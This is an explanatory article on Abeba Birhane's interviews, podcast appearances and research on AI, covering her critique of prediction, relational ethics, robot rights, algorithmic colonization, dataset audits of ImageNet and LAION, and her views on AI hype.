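# Abeba Birhane's interviews and podcast appearances on AI

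## Who Abeba Birhane is and what she argued in her first interviews

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies how AI systems affect people and what goes into the datasets behind them. She first studied physics in Ethiopia, then moved to Ireland, studied psychology and philosophy, and took a master's degree in cognitive science. After a year at an advertising agency, she started a doctorate at University College Dublin, where she defended her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, in December 2021. She then became a senior fellow in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation, and in 2024 she founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity, where she is an assistant professor. Her Trinity staff page, *Dr. Abeba Birhane*, also lists her as a member of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and Ireland's AI Advisory Council, and notes her place on *Time*'s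 2023 list of the most influential people in AI.

Some terms recur in her interviews. A training dataset is the text, images or other records an AI model learns from, and a dataset audit is a systematic check of its contents for things such as slurs, pornography or stereotyped captions. Birhane has helped audit LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, public sets of about 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs gathered from the web. Scaling means improving AI models by using more data, larger models and more computing power. AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Corporate capture occurs when companies shape the research, public debate or regulation that should hold them to account. AI for Good is the claim that AI serves social goals, and the name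 of a yearly UN summit in Geneva, where Birhane spoke in 2025. Relational ethics is her approach, which judges a technology by its effect on relations between people and starts from those it harms most. Algorithmic colonization is her name for foreign technology firms gaining control over data, infrastructure and decisions in Africa.

She was still a doctoral student when she gave four of the interviews that set out her position: *Algorithmic Injustices* (2020) on TWIML AI, a podcast for machine-learning engineers; *Robot Rights?* on The Radical AI Podcast; *Algorithmic Colonisation with Abeba Birhane* (2020) by ETC Group, which monitors new technologies; and *Gathering Data in Machine Learning with Abeba Birhane* on Greater Than Code. ThinkND's panel *Machine Learning and Power* dates from the same years. University College Dublin's *Anything that can be used against you will be used against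 you* (2022), C/Change's *What Machine Learning Assumes About the World* and The Good Robot's *Changing Computing Cultures with Abeba Birhane* came later, followed by *Artificial Intelligence Ethicology (WILL A.I. CRASH OUT?) with Dr. Abeba Birhane* on the popular-science podcast Ologies. The table also includes two talks, Mind & Life Institute's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *Computer Says MozFest*.

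| Date | Outlet | Host | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2020 | TWIML AI, no. 348 | Sam Charrington | Relational ethics, robot rights |
| 27 May 2020 | The Radical AI Podcast, episode 11 | Dylan Doyle-Burke, Jessie J. Smith | Robot rights, prediction, Africa |
| 18 September 2020 | ETC Group | Zahra Moloo | Algorithmic colonization |
| 30 December 2020 | Greater Than Code, no. 215 | Panel | Measuring and scoring people |
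| 2021 or earlier | ThinkND | Elizabeth Renieris, Kirsten Martin | Machine learning and power |
| 15 February 2022 | University College Dublin | Not named | Blind trust in AI, emotion recognition |
| About 2022 | C/Change | Not named | What models leave out, decolonial AI |
| 13 October 2022 | Mind & Life Institute (talk) | None | AI's failure to capture behaviour |
| January 2023 | The Good Robot | Eleanor Drage, Kerry Mackereth | Pseudoscience, computing culture |
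| May 2025 | Ologies | Alie Ward | General questions about AI |
| Late 2025 | *Computer Says MozFest* (talk) | None | Her Geneva keynote, uncut |

### Why she thinks people resist prediction

Birhane trained in embodied cognitive science, a small branch of the field that rejects the idea that thinking happens inside the brain and that researchers can isolate it from its surroundings and study it in a laboratory. On the embodied view, a person's mind includes tools, other people, culture and history. The notes to Greater Than Code summarize this view with a slogan against Descartes: "a person is a person through other persons".

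She thought this improved on the older picture but was incomplete, because her colleagues had included the social environment and left out inequality. On The Radical AI Podcast, she said that the higher someone stands in society, the more choice they have over which technologies influence them. Because of this gap, her interest moved from cognition towards ethics, and she turned to Black feminist and decolonial writers, who had studied power in more detail than cognitive scientists had.

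Her argument about prediction starts from the claim that people are complex adaptive systems. They constantly adjust to their circumstances and to one another, so there is no fixed list of ways they might act. On The Good Robot she called such systems non-compressible, meaning no dataset or model can replace them without losing something that matters. A modeller can capture at best a "snapshot of a moving target".

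Machine learning usually assumes the opposite, that data points are independent and identically distributed (IID). This means that every example comes from the same probability distribution, *P*, and no example influences another. Training searches for a rule with a low average error on a sample from *P*, and that low error carries over to new cases only if they also come from *P*. TWIML AI gives the example of someone who behaves one way at work and another way at a party. If a system is trained only on that person's behavior at work, there is no reason to expect its rule to hold at the party.

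This shows that predictions about people will often be wrong, but not that they will be unjust, since random errors would affect everyone alike. The injustice comes from the data, which come from an unequal society, and from what people do with the output. For example, a bank that has rarely lent money in a poor district has few records of repayment there, so its model may give the next applicant from that district a low score. If the bank refuses her, she can't build the record that would have raised her score. Birhane said on The Radical AI Podcast that such systems create "a certain type of future that resembles the past".

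She also doesn't accept that the data were neutral to begin with. She was teaching data science in Dublin at the time, and her students kept assuming that data already exist in the world, ready to be collected. In practice, an analyst chooses a question, leaves out some records, fills in missing values and interprets the result. She argued that people who believe they have a view from nowhere have usually taken the existing order as their standard of what is normal.

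Birhane gave ETC Group the example of a face-recognition system that an African country imports for security. If the foreign developer trained it on faces quite unlike the ones it will scan, it will make more mistakes. Many complaints about biased AI address only this problem, which better data would reduce. But even if Ethiopia built its own system and trained and tested it on Ethiopian faces, she said, it couldn't pick out suspicious or trustworthy people, because suspiciousness and trustworthiness are psychological and social characteristics that nobody can read off a face. The people who label the training photographs can only give their opinions about who looks suspicious, and the system then repeats those opinions at scale. Her point has much less force against software that only matches a traveller to a passport photograph, because that task has a right answer and better data make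 the system more accurate.

She has the same complaint about software that claims to detect emotion or predict gender, which she calls pseudoscience. On The Good Robot she said that between the 1950s and the 1970s researchers had debunked the idea that inner states can be read from outward expressions. But Paul Ekman's studies of facial expression, on which much emotion-recognition software draws, come from the end of that period, and psychologists still argue about them. She could make her case with the more modest claim that facial expressions are too unreliable a guide to feelings to determine whether someone gets a job.

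One objection to Birhane's argument is that a prediction can be useful without capturing a whole person. A hospital can forecast how many of next month's thousand patients will miss their appointments without understanding any one of them. Her wording sometimes allows for this. She told ETC Group that nobody can predict "with precision" what a person will do, which is compatible with predictions being right on average. At other times she has called human behaviour simply unpredictable, which is too strong if it means that forecasts are never better than guessing.

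She concedes part of the objection. She told C/Change that simplifying has benefits, because people who stop questioning every assumption can get on with the modelling and produce something. At the end of the Greater Than Code episode, when a panellist credited science for breaking things into parts, she agreed that it was "not all bad" but added that people forget to put the pieces back together. Her reply is therefore that modellers, and those who buy from them, mistake the model for reality. That is a good reply when an official uses a score to decide about one person, who suffers the full effects of a mistake, but a poor one when a manager uses an average to decide how many nurses to hire. Birhane doesn't make this distinction herself, though nearly all of her cases (hiring, credit, policing, welfare) are of the first kind, where her argument is strongest.

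### Relational ethics

Birhane proposed relational ethics, rather than better prediction, as a guide for the people who build these systems. Her proposal won the best paper award at the 2019 Black in AI workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and she published a fuller version as *Algorithmic injustice* (2021). She told University College Dublin that the core of the approach is to "zoom out and look at the structures of society" and to question the model itself.

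If a firm's hiring model turned down too many women, an engineer would normally choose a measure of fairness and adjust the data or the model until the gap closed. Someone following Birhane would start with the women, by asking why they were at risk in the first place, what the rejections do to them, and whether the firm should be scoring applicants at all. They would try to understand the problem before predicting anything, and would keep any answer open to revision because the society that produced the problem keeps changing.

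On The Good Robot, she contrasted this with the habit of turning everything into a problem with a solution, which she thinks computer scientists learn from their first day of training. She credited the habit with a great deal of engineering, but said that some things are not problems. Her example was friction, which designers of "frictionless" technology try to remove from daily life, although people discover what they share and where they differ through friction with others. She allowed that irregularities in a dataset may have a technical fix, but said that the widening of inequality through datasets and models does not, because addressing it requires a change in society.

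This leaves a working engineer with little to go on. TWIML AI called the practical side "still a very tricky problem", and Birhane answered there that the best anyone can do for now is acknowledge the changing context and keep revising. She later offered more on The Good Robot, where she borrowed an exercise from the computer scientist Ria Kalluri. It involves picturing a technology that would free the most oppressed people twenty or thirty years from now, then working backwards to what one would have to build today. She also says that some products, including emotion recognition, shouldn't exist. That is clear guidance, but it is hard to reconcile with her view that ethical questions must never reach a conclusion.

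In the analytic tradition, relational ethics typically concerns what one party owes another and who may hold whom responsible when someone breaks the norms of a relationship. In *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, Kwak and Stefflbauer ask whether such frameworks are compatible with Birhane's work, given her criticism of Western rationalism. She had already said on The Radical AI Podcast that analytic philosophers generalize until they lose sight of particular events. By then she had also grown wary of the word "ethics" because large companies had turned it into a public-relations stunt, and she had removed the hashtag from her Twitter biography.

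### Robot rights

Her main example of overly abstract ethics was the debate over whether robots should have rights. She and Jelle van Dijk of the University of Twente responded in 2020 with a paper, *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, which grew out of arguments on Twitter. According to TWIML AI, they make two arguments. The first, drawn from embodied cognitive science, is that only beings that live in a body and among others can have rights. Robots don't live this way, so the question of granting or denying them rights never arises. The second is that robots depend on human labour, which talk of autonomous machines hides. People label images for them and keep them working, many for very low pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

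On The Radical AI Podcast three months later, she added a political argument. She said that companies already have rights, and that giving rights to their products would extend the companies' own rights and help them avoid responsibility. She recalled that a Starship delivery robot had blocked a wheelchair user's path, and thought ethicists should discuss events like that. She said that a robot is a tool that extends what people can do, and that giving it rights would be like giving rights to her hand.

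According to TWIML AI, Birhane said that AI will never be truly autonomous. On The Radical AI Podcast, she said only that no autonomous entity exists at the moment and that there might be one in the future. If one is possible, her labour argument depends on how machines develop. Her argument from embodiment would still apply even if machines no longer needed human help.

David Gunkel of Northern Illinois University, whom the Sentience Institute has interviewed on its podcast, is the best-known defender of robot rights as a question worth asking. In his book *Robot Rights* he separates whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*, and argues that answering one does not settle the other. The law already grants rights to companies, which have no minds. Gunkel also doubts that moral standing should wait for proof of an inner property such as consciousness, and looks instead at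 how people and machines relate to each other in practice. This is awkward for Birhane because her own argument is also relational.

When the hosts asked about pushback, she said that it had come from individual researchers, mainly on Twitter, and that people who play down the harm these systems do have no business calling themselves ethicists. Her reply concerns priorities and doesn't refute Gunkel's distinction, since a scholar can study both questions. Her point about companies is stronger. A legislature that gave robots legal standing could write rules to keep their makers liable, but those makers would have every reason to lobby against them. In 2024 she and van Dijk returned to the subject with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale in the paper *Debunking robot rights metaphysically, ethically, and legally*.

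### Algorithmic colonization

Her argument about Africa began at a large technology conference in Morocco in 2019, attended by ministers, UN officials, companies and AI researchers. She was excited to be there, but speaker after speaker described a tool already in use in Europe or the United States that would help Africans to "leapfrog" out of poverty. Hardly anyone asked whom the tools would leave out or harm. Frustrated, she wrote a blog post, which she turned into an essay for *Real Life* magazine and then into a journal article. In the article, Birhane (2020) argues that technology monopolies present exploitation as a favour, for example when they offer to bank the "unbanked" or connect the "unconnected".

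On The Good Robot, Birhane said that digital colonialism is subtler than traditional colonialism, in which colonizers invaded, took resources and imposed their language and customs. Technology makers present their products as progress, and the makers' norms and aims gradually become the ordinary way of doing things, which leads to dependence. She told ETC Group that Nigeria imports roughly 90 per cent of its software and infrastructure, a figure she gave from memory, and that such imports also weaken Africans' capacity to build their own. She also disliked talk of "data mining" on a "data-rich continent", which reminded her of colonial powers digging for minerals and treats the people who supply the data as things. Her most concrete example was the undersea cables that carry Africa's internet traffic. A handful of corporations, including Facebook and Google, lay and control these cables with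 almost no regulation, she said, and African countries lack the resources to refuse.

Zahra Moloo, the ETC Group host, raised the objection that Africa needs these technologies. Birhane answered that it depends on how they are used, and that she becomes more sceptical the closer a system comes to judging people, as in security or health. She granted that data can be part of the solution. In its summary of her article, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar distinction between what algorithms could do for African healthcare and farming and what monopolies do with them. Its example of what monopolies do is microfinance, which was promoted as a way to rescue the poor but made the rich richer.

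She was less careful on The Radical AI Podcast, where she said that she did not wholly object to importing technology and later that nobody can import it without colonialism. The milder statement is easier to defend. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a real weakness, but showing that a cable or a loan app leaves people worse off requires comparing it with what they would otherwise have had. In the interviews, Birhane gives examples but does not make that comparison. The word "colonization" also suggests force. She accepts that the force is missing but answers that consent means little when the same few firms own the infrastructure.

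Birhane's remedy is to support local experts who work on local problems, and her favourite example comes from outside Africa. She told C/Change that Māori in New Zealand recorded more than 300 hours of speech from their elders and built language and translation tools so that younger people could learn from it. They wrote their own data principles and kept the recordings away from corporations. The tools also use machine learning, and they compress a living language into statistics just as a commercial system would. Birhane had told the same interviewer that nobody can neatly capture language in data, yet she held the project up as truly decolonial AI because the community owns the data and decides what the tools are for.

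## What she says about training data and scale

The Māori project's members recorded their own data, so they knew what it contained. Birhane became known to the press for arguing that most people who train AI models don't know what their data contains, and that web datasets don't become cleaner as they grow.

She did her doctorate in a computer science laboratory, among people who built machine-learning models. She told *Time* that she noticed how little attention they paid to where their data came from, according to Trinity News' *Trinity professor Abeba Birhane named to inaugural TIME100 AI List*. In July 2024 she told the Associated Press that she had found it strange that hardly anyone asked, "What's in my dataset?" The interview ran as ABC News' *AI industry is influencing the world*.

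Around the start of 2023, Birhane said on For Tech's Sake, a podcast that Silicon Republic co-produces, that any dataset collected from the internet is "always guaranteed to be problematic". She said every one she had audited contained illegal, offensive or stereotyped material. An unfiltered collection of billions of items from the web will almost certainly contain some, but her claim doesn't establish how much. She also told the hosts that a completely clean dataset is unrealistic, because what counts as bias depends on who is looking, and that developers should aim for data that represent as many perspectives as possible.

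### The audits of 2020 and 2021

Her first well-known audit, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), examined ImageNet, which has over 14 million images in 21,841 categories, and 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT researchers had built from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The MIT team had taken its labels from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs, so the dataset used racist and misogynistic slurs as category names. Prabhu and Birhane found pornography in ImageNet, including photographs taken up women's skirts, according to WIRED UK's profile of Birhane, *AI Is Steeped in Big Tech’s ‘Digital Colonialism’* (2023).

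The MIT team apologized and withdrew Tiny Images two days after the study came out. Researchers had used it for more than a decade. Its size, which had made it attractive, also made it very hard to repair. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes the team's explanation that the dataset was too large, and its images too small, for people to recognize what many of them showed.

A year later, Birhane and colleagues reported that LAION-400M returned explicit pornography for words such as "mummy" and "aunty". This time the dataset stayed online, and by the WIRED UK profile its makers had expanded it to more than 5 billion images and won an award. Birhane said in the profile that anyone can gather data by trawling the internet, but checking it takes time and money, so outside researchers end up doing it.

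Birhane told WIRED UK that looking at racist images and rape scenes for hours is depressing and "really can be traumatizing". She used to love working in cafés but had to stop because, as she told *Time*, her screen is "not safe for work" most of the time. In a 2023 profile by Shandukani Mulaudzi for the Mozilla Foundation, she said somebody has to do the work, because otherwise people at the margins of society, often people who look like her, end up harmed.

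### The TIME100 AI list

*Time* published its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI on 7 September 2023. Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, explains that editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone they chose. They wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies working on ethical questions, and innovators applying AI to social problems. The list therefore records the editors' judgement of influence and doesn't rank anyone's research. Jacobs also discloses that *Time*'s owners had invested in AI companies.

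In a statement in Trinity College Dublin's *Professor Abeba Birhane named to TIME’s inaugural TIME100 AI list* (2023), Birhane said there was so much noise about generative AI that people struggled to tell hype from reality. She called the many new lawsuits over data harvesting an interesting development and said that, if this continued, it could lead to more responsible ways of collecting data.

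### What machine-learning papers value

Birhane told the Associated Press that AI researchers describe their field as "just maths", objective and neutral. She, Kalluri and four other co-authors tested that description in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality presented as desirable in more than 3,500 sentences.

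They identified 59 such values. The most common were performance, in 96 per cent of papers, generalization (89 per cent), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent didn't mention any need in society, and only 15 per cent gave reasons for thinking their project met one. One paper discussed possible harms and another mentioned them. Over the decade, the share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent.

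The ranking of values is more reliable than the individual labels. Pairs of readers agreed 87 per cent of the time, but most values are missing from most sentences, so readers would often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.45, which the team calls moderate. Readers agreed more closely on how common the values were relative to one another, at 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1. The team deliberately chose highly cited papers, so the percentages describe papers the field treats as models of success rather than typical papers. The newest papers date from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began asking authors to write about the broader impact of their work.

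When the Associated Press interviewer asked whether scaling up was one of the values, Birhane replied that scale is "considered the holy grail of success". (The printed interview swaps the question and answer labels here.) But scale isn't among the study's six leading values. People who build datasets provide better evidence for her reply. The Google researchers who built the image-text dataset ALIGN, for example, wrote that scaling up could spare developers "heavy work on data curation and annotation".

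*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the question to more of computer science by using software to label the values in abstracts. Birhane's team had tried automatic labelling and rejected it because keyword searches and simple classifiers missed subtly expressed values. Labelling only abstracts also misses the discussion sections, where writers would be most likely to mention harms. The 2025 paper lists analysing introductions and full papers among its next steps.

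### How the hate-scaling study worked

Her best-known claim about scale comes from *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), which compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a dataset of 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. LAION built both datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It kept a pair only if CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits an image, scored it highly enough.

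The two datasets come in 160 files. The team drew 100,000 captions at random from each file, which made 3.2 million from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger. They ran these through pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities was above 0.5. The team called the result the Hate Content Rate:

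Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions that failed) ÷ (captions sampled)

In LAION-400M, 0.298 per cent of captions failed, compared with 0.344 per cent in LAION-2B-en, a relative rise of 15 per cent. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset (0.304 per cent) with the lowest for the larger one (0.341 per cent). The larger dataset also had the higher rate at every other cut-off the team tried.

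At these rates, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million failing captions and LAION-2B-en about 8 million. If the rate had stayed at 0.298 per cent, the larger dataset would have contained 6.9 million. Most of the increase therefore comes from having more captions, and the higher rate accounts for roughly 1.1 million.

Pysentimiento reads only captions, so it can wrongly flag a harmless one and pass a vile image whose caption is bland. It gave a probability of 0.90 for hate to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, and 0.52 for aggression to a joke about burning a pair of trousers. The comparison would still hold if such mistakes were equally common in both datasets. But only three captions in a thousand fail, so a slightly larger share of political headlines or joke T-shirts in the new material could produce much of the rise. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues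 (2023) say in *Into the LAION's Den*, their revised version of the dataset audit, that they know of no research on how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English. They ask others to repeat the test with different programs.

### Do scaling laws fail for training data?

Birhane told the Associated Press that this was "a very conclusive finding" and that "scaling laws don't really hold up when it comes to training data". The study doesn't support the second statement if "scaling laws" has its usual meaning. A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as developers add data, parameters or computing power. In its simplest form, the error *L* depends on the amount of data *D* as *L* = (*c*/*D*)^*α*, where *c* and *α* are positive constants, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. The law doesn't describe how many captions are hateful. A model can become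 better at recognizing objects while its training data become more hateful, as happened here. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.9 to 75.4 per cent when developers trained the same kind of model on the larger dataset.

The study counts against the belief that "scale beats noise", which she also described in the interview. The belief is partly true, but more data cancels out errors only when they differ from one example to the next. If many photographs of dogs have captions with irrelevant words, those words vary while "dog" keeps recurring, so a model with enough examples learns the right word. But when captions across the web insult the same groups in the same ways, a model trained on more of them learns the insults more exactly.

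A larger random sample from the same source should have about the same rate of hateful captions as a smaller one. Since the rate rose, something besides size probably changed. Birhane and colleagues suggest two causes. LAION's makers may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, and they lowered the CLIP score that a pair needed from 0.30 to 0.28. Because the two datasets differ in both size and filtering, comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of looser selection. Birhane was more careful in *Time*, where she said that the team had wanted to test the idea that "as you scale up, your problems disappear", and the problems in these two datasets did not disappear.

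### What happened to the models

The same study tested models that developers had trained on each dataset. The team used the Chicago Face Dataset, which contains photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. The people gave consent, were paid and stated their own race and gender. A CLIP-type model measures how closely a picture matches a sentence. For each face, the team recorded the best match among eight sentences of the form "A photo of a criminal". The eight labels were human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. All but "human being" came from a bias test that OpenAI had run on its own model.

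| Training dataset | Accuracy on ImageNet | Faces labelled "human being" | Black men labelled "criminal" | Black women labelled "criminal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed dataset | 75.3% | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 73.9% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 75.4% | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

These percentages don't predict how often a product would call someone a criminal, because the model had to choose one of eight labels, seven of them offensive, with no option such as "a man in a grey T-shirt". The gaps between models and between groups are more informative, because every model had the same options. But a rise of 0.046 percentage points in hateful captions is a weak explanation for a jump of 63 points in how a model labels Black men. The model trained on the larger dataset was also trained for longer. The LAION-400M model went through its data 32 times, or about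 13 billion examples, compared with 32 billion for the other model, according to its file name.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 14 models and got a more mixed result. In the larger models, the probability of labelling a Black man as a criminal rose by 65 per cent with the bigger dataset, and for a Latino man by 69 per cent. In the smaller models, it fell by 20 per cent for Black men and 47 per cent for Latino men. One small model's figures show that these falls are in percentage points, as its rate for Black men went from 99.5 to 79.6 per cent. In another small model, the rate fell from 89 to 49 per cent for Black men and from 63 to 27 per cent for white men, so Black men went from 1.4 times as likely as white men to receive the label to 1.8 times as likely.

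The 14 models are saved versions of five designs, only three of which came in versions for both datasets. Only one of those three is large, so the alarming result depends on a single design, which the team had already tested in 2023. When the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the study, it made the general claim that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, but the results for the two small designs contradict this. The papers' results also differ on the "human being" label, which became rarer with scale in 2023 and more common in 2024.

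Other researchers have found support for part of her case. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the human habit of judging someone's character from their face. They found that the larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. This finding fits the idea that models trained on more web data reproduce the web's prejudices more closely, and it doesn't depend on a hate detector.

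### What filtering achieves

LAION gives each image a score that estimates how likely it is to be unsafe, and recommends discarding images that score 0.5 or more. Birhane and colleagues checked how this filter would affect the captions in LAION-2B-en. Pysentimiento rated about 6 per cent of the discarded images' captions as probably hateful. Among the images kept, the rate was 0.24 per cent, down roughly 30 per cent from 0.344 per cent before filtering. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women, though the pictures they accompanied were harmless.

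They recommend filtering text and images together and publishing the raw scores, so that someone building a tool for children's books can set a stricter limit than someone building one for stock photographs. They also warn that filters can erase marginalized languages and identities, because hate detectors often misclassify African-American English as abuse.

Careful data selection can greatly reduce some failures. *DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of choosing training data from the web, reports that its models classified at most 0.1 per cent of faces in any group as non-human. One of the models still labelled 20.7 per cent of Black men in another face dataset as women.

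Birhane thinks cleaning training data is necessary but not enough. In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Mulaudzi reports that eight years later a search for "gorilla" in the app still returned nothing, because the company had removed the references to apes. Birhane would have corrected the labels and consulted Black scholars on the history of the comparison. She says such problems are "rooted in society and history", so a developer who only removes bad examples will miss why they keep appearing.

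### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced, in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, that LAION-5B contained known images of child sexual abuse. LAION-5B is the larger collection from which LAION-2B-en comes, and developers had used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped identify the material, and the researchers reported the links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023). LAION took its datasets down. It later put LAION-5B back online with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024).

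Fewer than one image in a million was on the suspect list. A rate that low would be barely noticeable in a study like the one on hateful captions, but every such image is a crime against a child, so the count matters more than the rate. Birhane is right to worry about size here, because a bigger collection from the same source will contain more of these images. She told *Time* that with billions of items "it's chaos", and that nobody can look through them to diagnose the problems.

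When Stanford found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, Birhane wrote on Twitter that she wasn't surprised, according to Donestech's *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset*. Her own team had found illegal material in LAION that they left out of their paper. She was more worried about the datasets inside OpenAI, Meta and Google, which outside auditors rarely see. She was sure those were "much worse". Stanford could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. If developers face scandal only when they publish their datasets, they have a reason to stop, and auditors will have less to examine.

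Her claim that the closed datasets are worse is a guess. Large companies can afford more filtering than a non-profit, though they may not do it. Her face test offers a little indirect evidence, which is mixed. The model that OpenAI trained on its closed dataset classified fewer faces as human than the LAION-400M model did, but it labelled far fewer Black men as criminals than the LAION-2B-en model did. To settle the question, the companies would have to let auditors examine their datasets. She told the Associated Press that companies tend to act when the law requires it, and that they also react when public outrage threatens their reputation.

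## What she says about AI hype and existential risk

Few outsiders can inspect a closed model's data or code, so most of what the public hears about its abilities comes from the company selling it. Birhane thinks journalists, governments and researchers overestimate AI as a result, and she has said so repeatedly since September 2023. She has said much less about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

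### Her remarks on hype

Birhane commented on noise and hype in a statement that Trinity College Dublin published when *Time* listed her. A month later, she wrote in Trinity News that AI tools were often "a solution in search of a problem", and that the problem was imaginary because it depended on hypothetical futures. Late that year, she told Silicon Republic that press coverage of generative AI was "extremely super-hyped" and seldom mentioned the drawbacks. She said that language models made up text that looked factual and that image generators reduced ideas to stereotypes.

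*AI For Good* (Birhane, 2024), a slide deck for a meeting of the philanthropic Omidyar Group on 5 March, has four slides under the heading "Over-hyped and misleading 'concerns'". Birhane doesn't name the concerns in the slides' text, but she may well have meant extinction, the most prominent fear about AI in the previous year.

She discussed the subject again in May 2025, in an episode of Ologies. The show notes list "how the 'godfathers' of AI feel about their creation" among the topics but don't give her opinion of their fears. According to ADAPT Centre's *Dr. Abeba Birhane Joins Ologies Podcast to Discuss the Ethics and Future* (2025), she also talked about misleading narratives that the industry spreads. The episode's reading list includes news reports that newer models hallucinated more and that McDonald's had ended a trial of AI at its drive-throughs.

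According to a summary of a later interview, The Brand Called You's *Rethinking AI*, she looks for real flaws in data, code and system failures instead of hypothetical risks. She also said that big companies' lobbying, funding and media influence push critics to the margins. The summary is undated, but the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age posted the interview on 28 April 2026.

Her fullest statement is in eolas Magazine's *Ensuring responsible and ethical design for AI*, an undated interview from 2024 or later. "We are at the peak of the AI hype cycle," she said, and complained that people portray AI as autonomous, intelligent and even god-like. She rejected claims that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. She also objected to the idea that AI's progress is unstoppable, arguing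 that people make these systems and can decide how to use them.

In November 2025 Birhane took the argument to the European Commission. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said in a budget speech that May that the Commission once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Scientists asked her to retract this in an open letter (reproduced in a Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The Commission had told them that von der Leyen's sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which the scientists called "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". More than 70 AI scientists had signed when the news broke, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Birhane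 and Kris Shrishak, a technologist at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told policymakers to stop "unscientific discourse" about AGI and superintelligence. By then the letter had more than 200 signatures.

Birhane's remarks make their strongest case taken together. Companies attract money when people believe that human-level machines are near, and few outsiders can check whether they are right. Governments that believe it buy systems that don't work well enough and write rules for machines that don't exist. Meanwhile, existing systems harm people who have little power to complain. She told eolas Magazine about a study of what she calls covert bias. A coherent sentence in African-American Vernacular English was rated "lazy" and "dirty", while the same sentence in standard English was rated "intelligent" and "brilliant", and an employer who used such a system might never notice the difference.

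This case combines three claims: that companies oversell current systems, that extinction is unlikely, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Any one of these could be true while another is false. For instance, a system could be oversold today and dangerous in five years, and a real danger could take up more of regulators' time than it deserves.

### What current systems can do

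Birhane told eolas Magazine that language models are "incredible technical feats" but at their core are prediction engines, which don't think or understand. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process sets no obvious limit on how good the output can be. If the most likely continuation of a mathematical argument is the correct next step, a model that predicts well enough will write correct proofs, whether or not it understands them in a human sense.

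Her evidence about reasoning is dated. She cited audits in which models struggled more with school mathematics as the questions became more complex. Pupils also struggle more with complex questions, so the finding suggests poor reasoning only if the models failed at questions that needed more steps but no new idea. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal.

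She also cited an audit in which summaries written by humans scored 81 per cent for coherence and those written by AI scored 47 per cent. She didn't name the audit or the models, so it's unclear how far the result applies to newer systems.

Tests of ordinary professional work support her claim better. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anyone selling agents as replacements for freelancers then was badly misleading their customers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A client would still get worse work than a professional's on nearly three projects in five. But the score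 had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, so a description of what AI can't do may be out of date within months.

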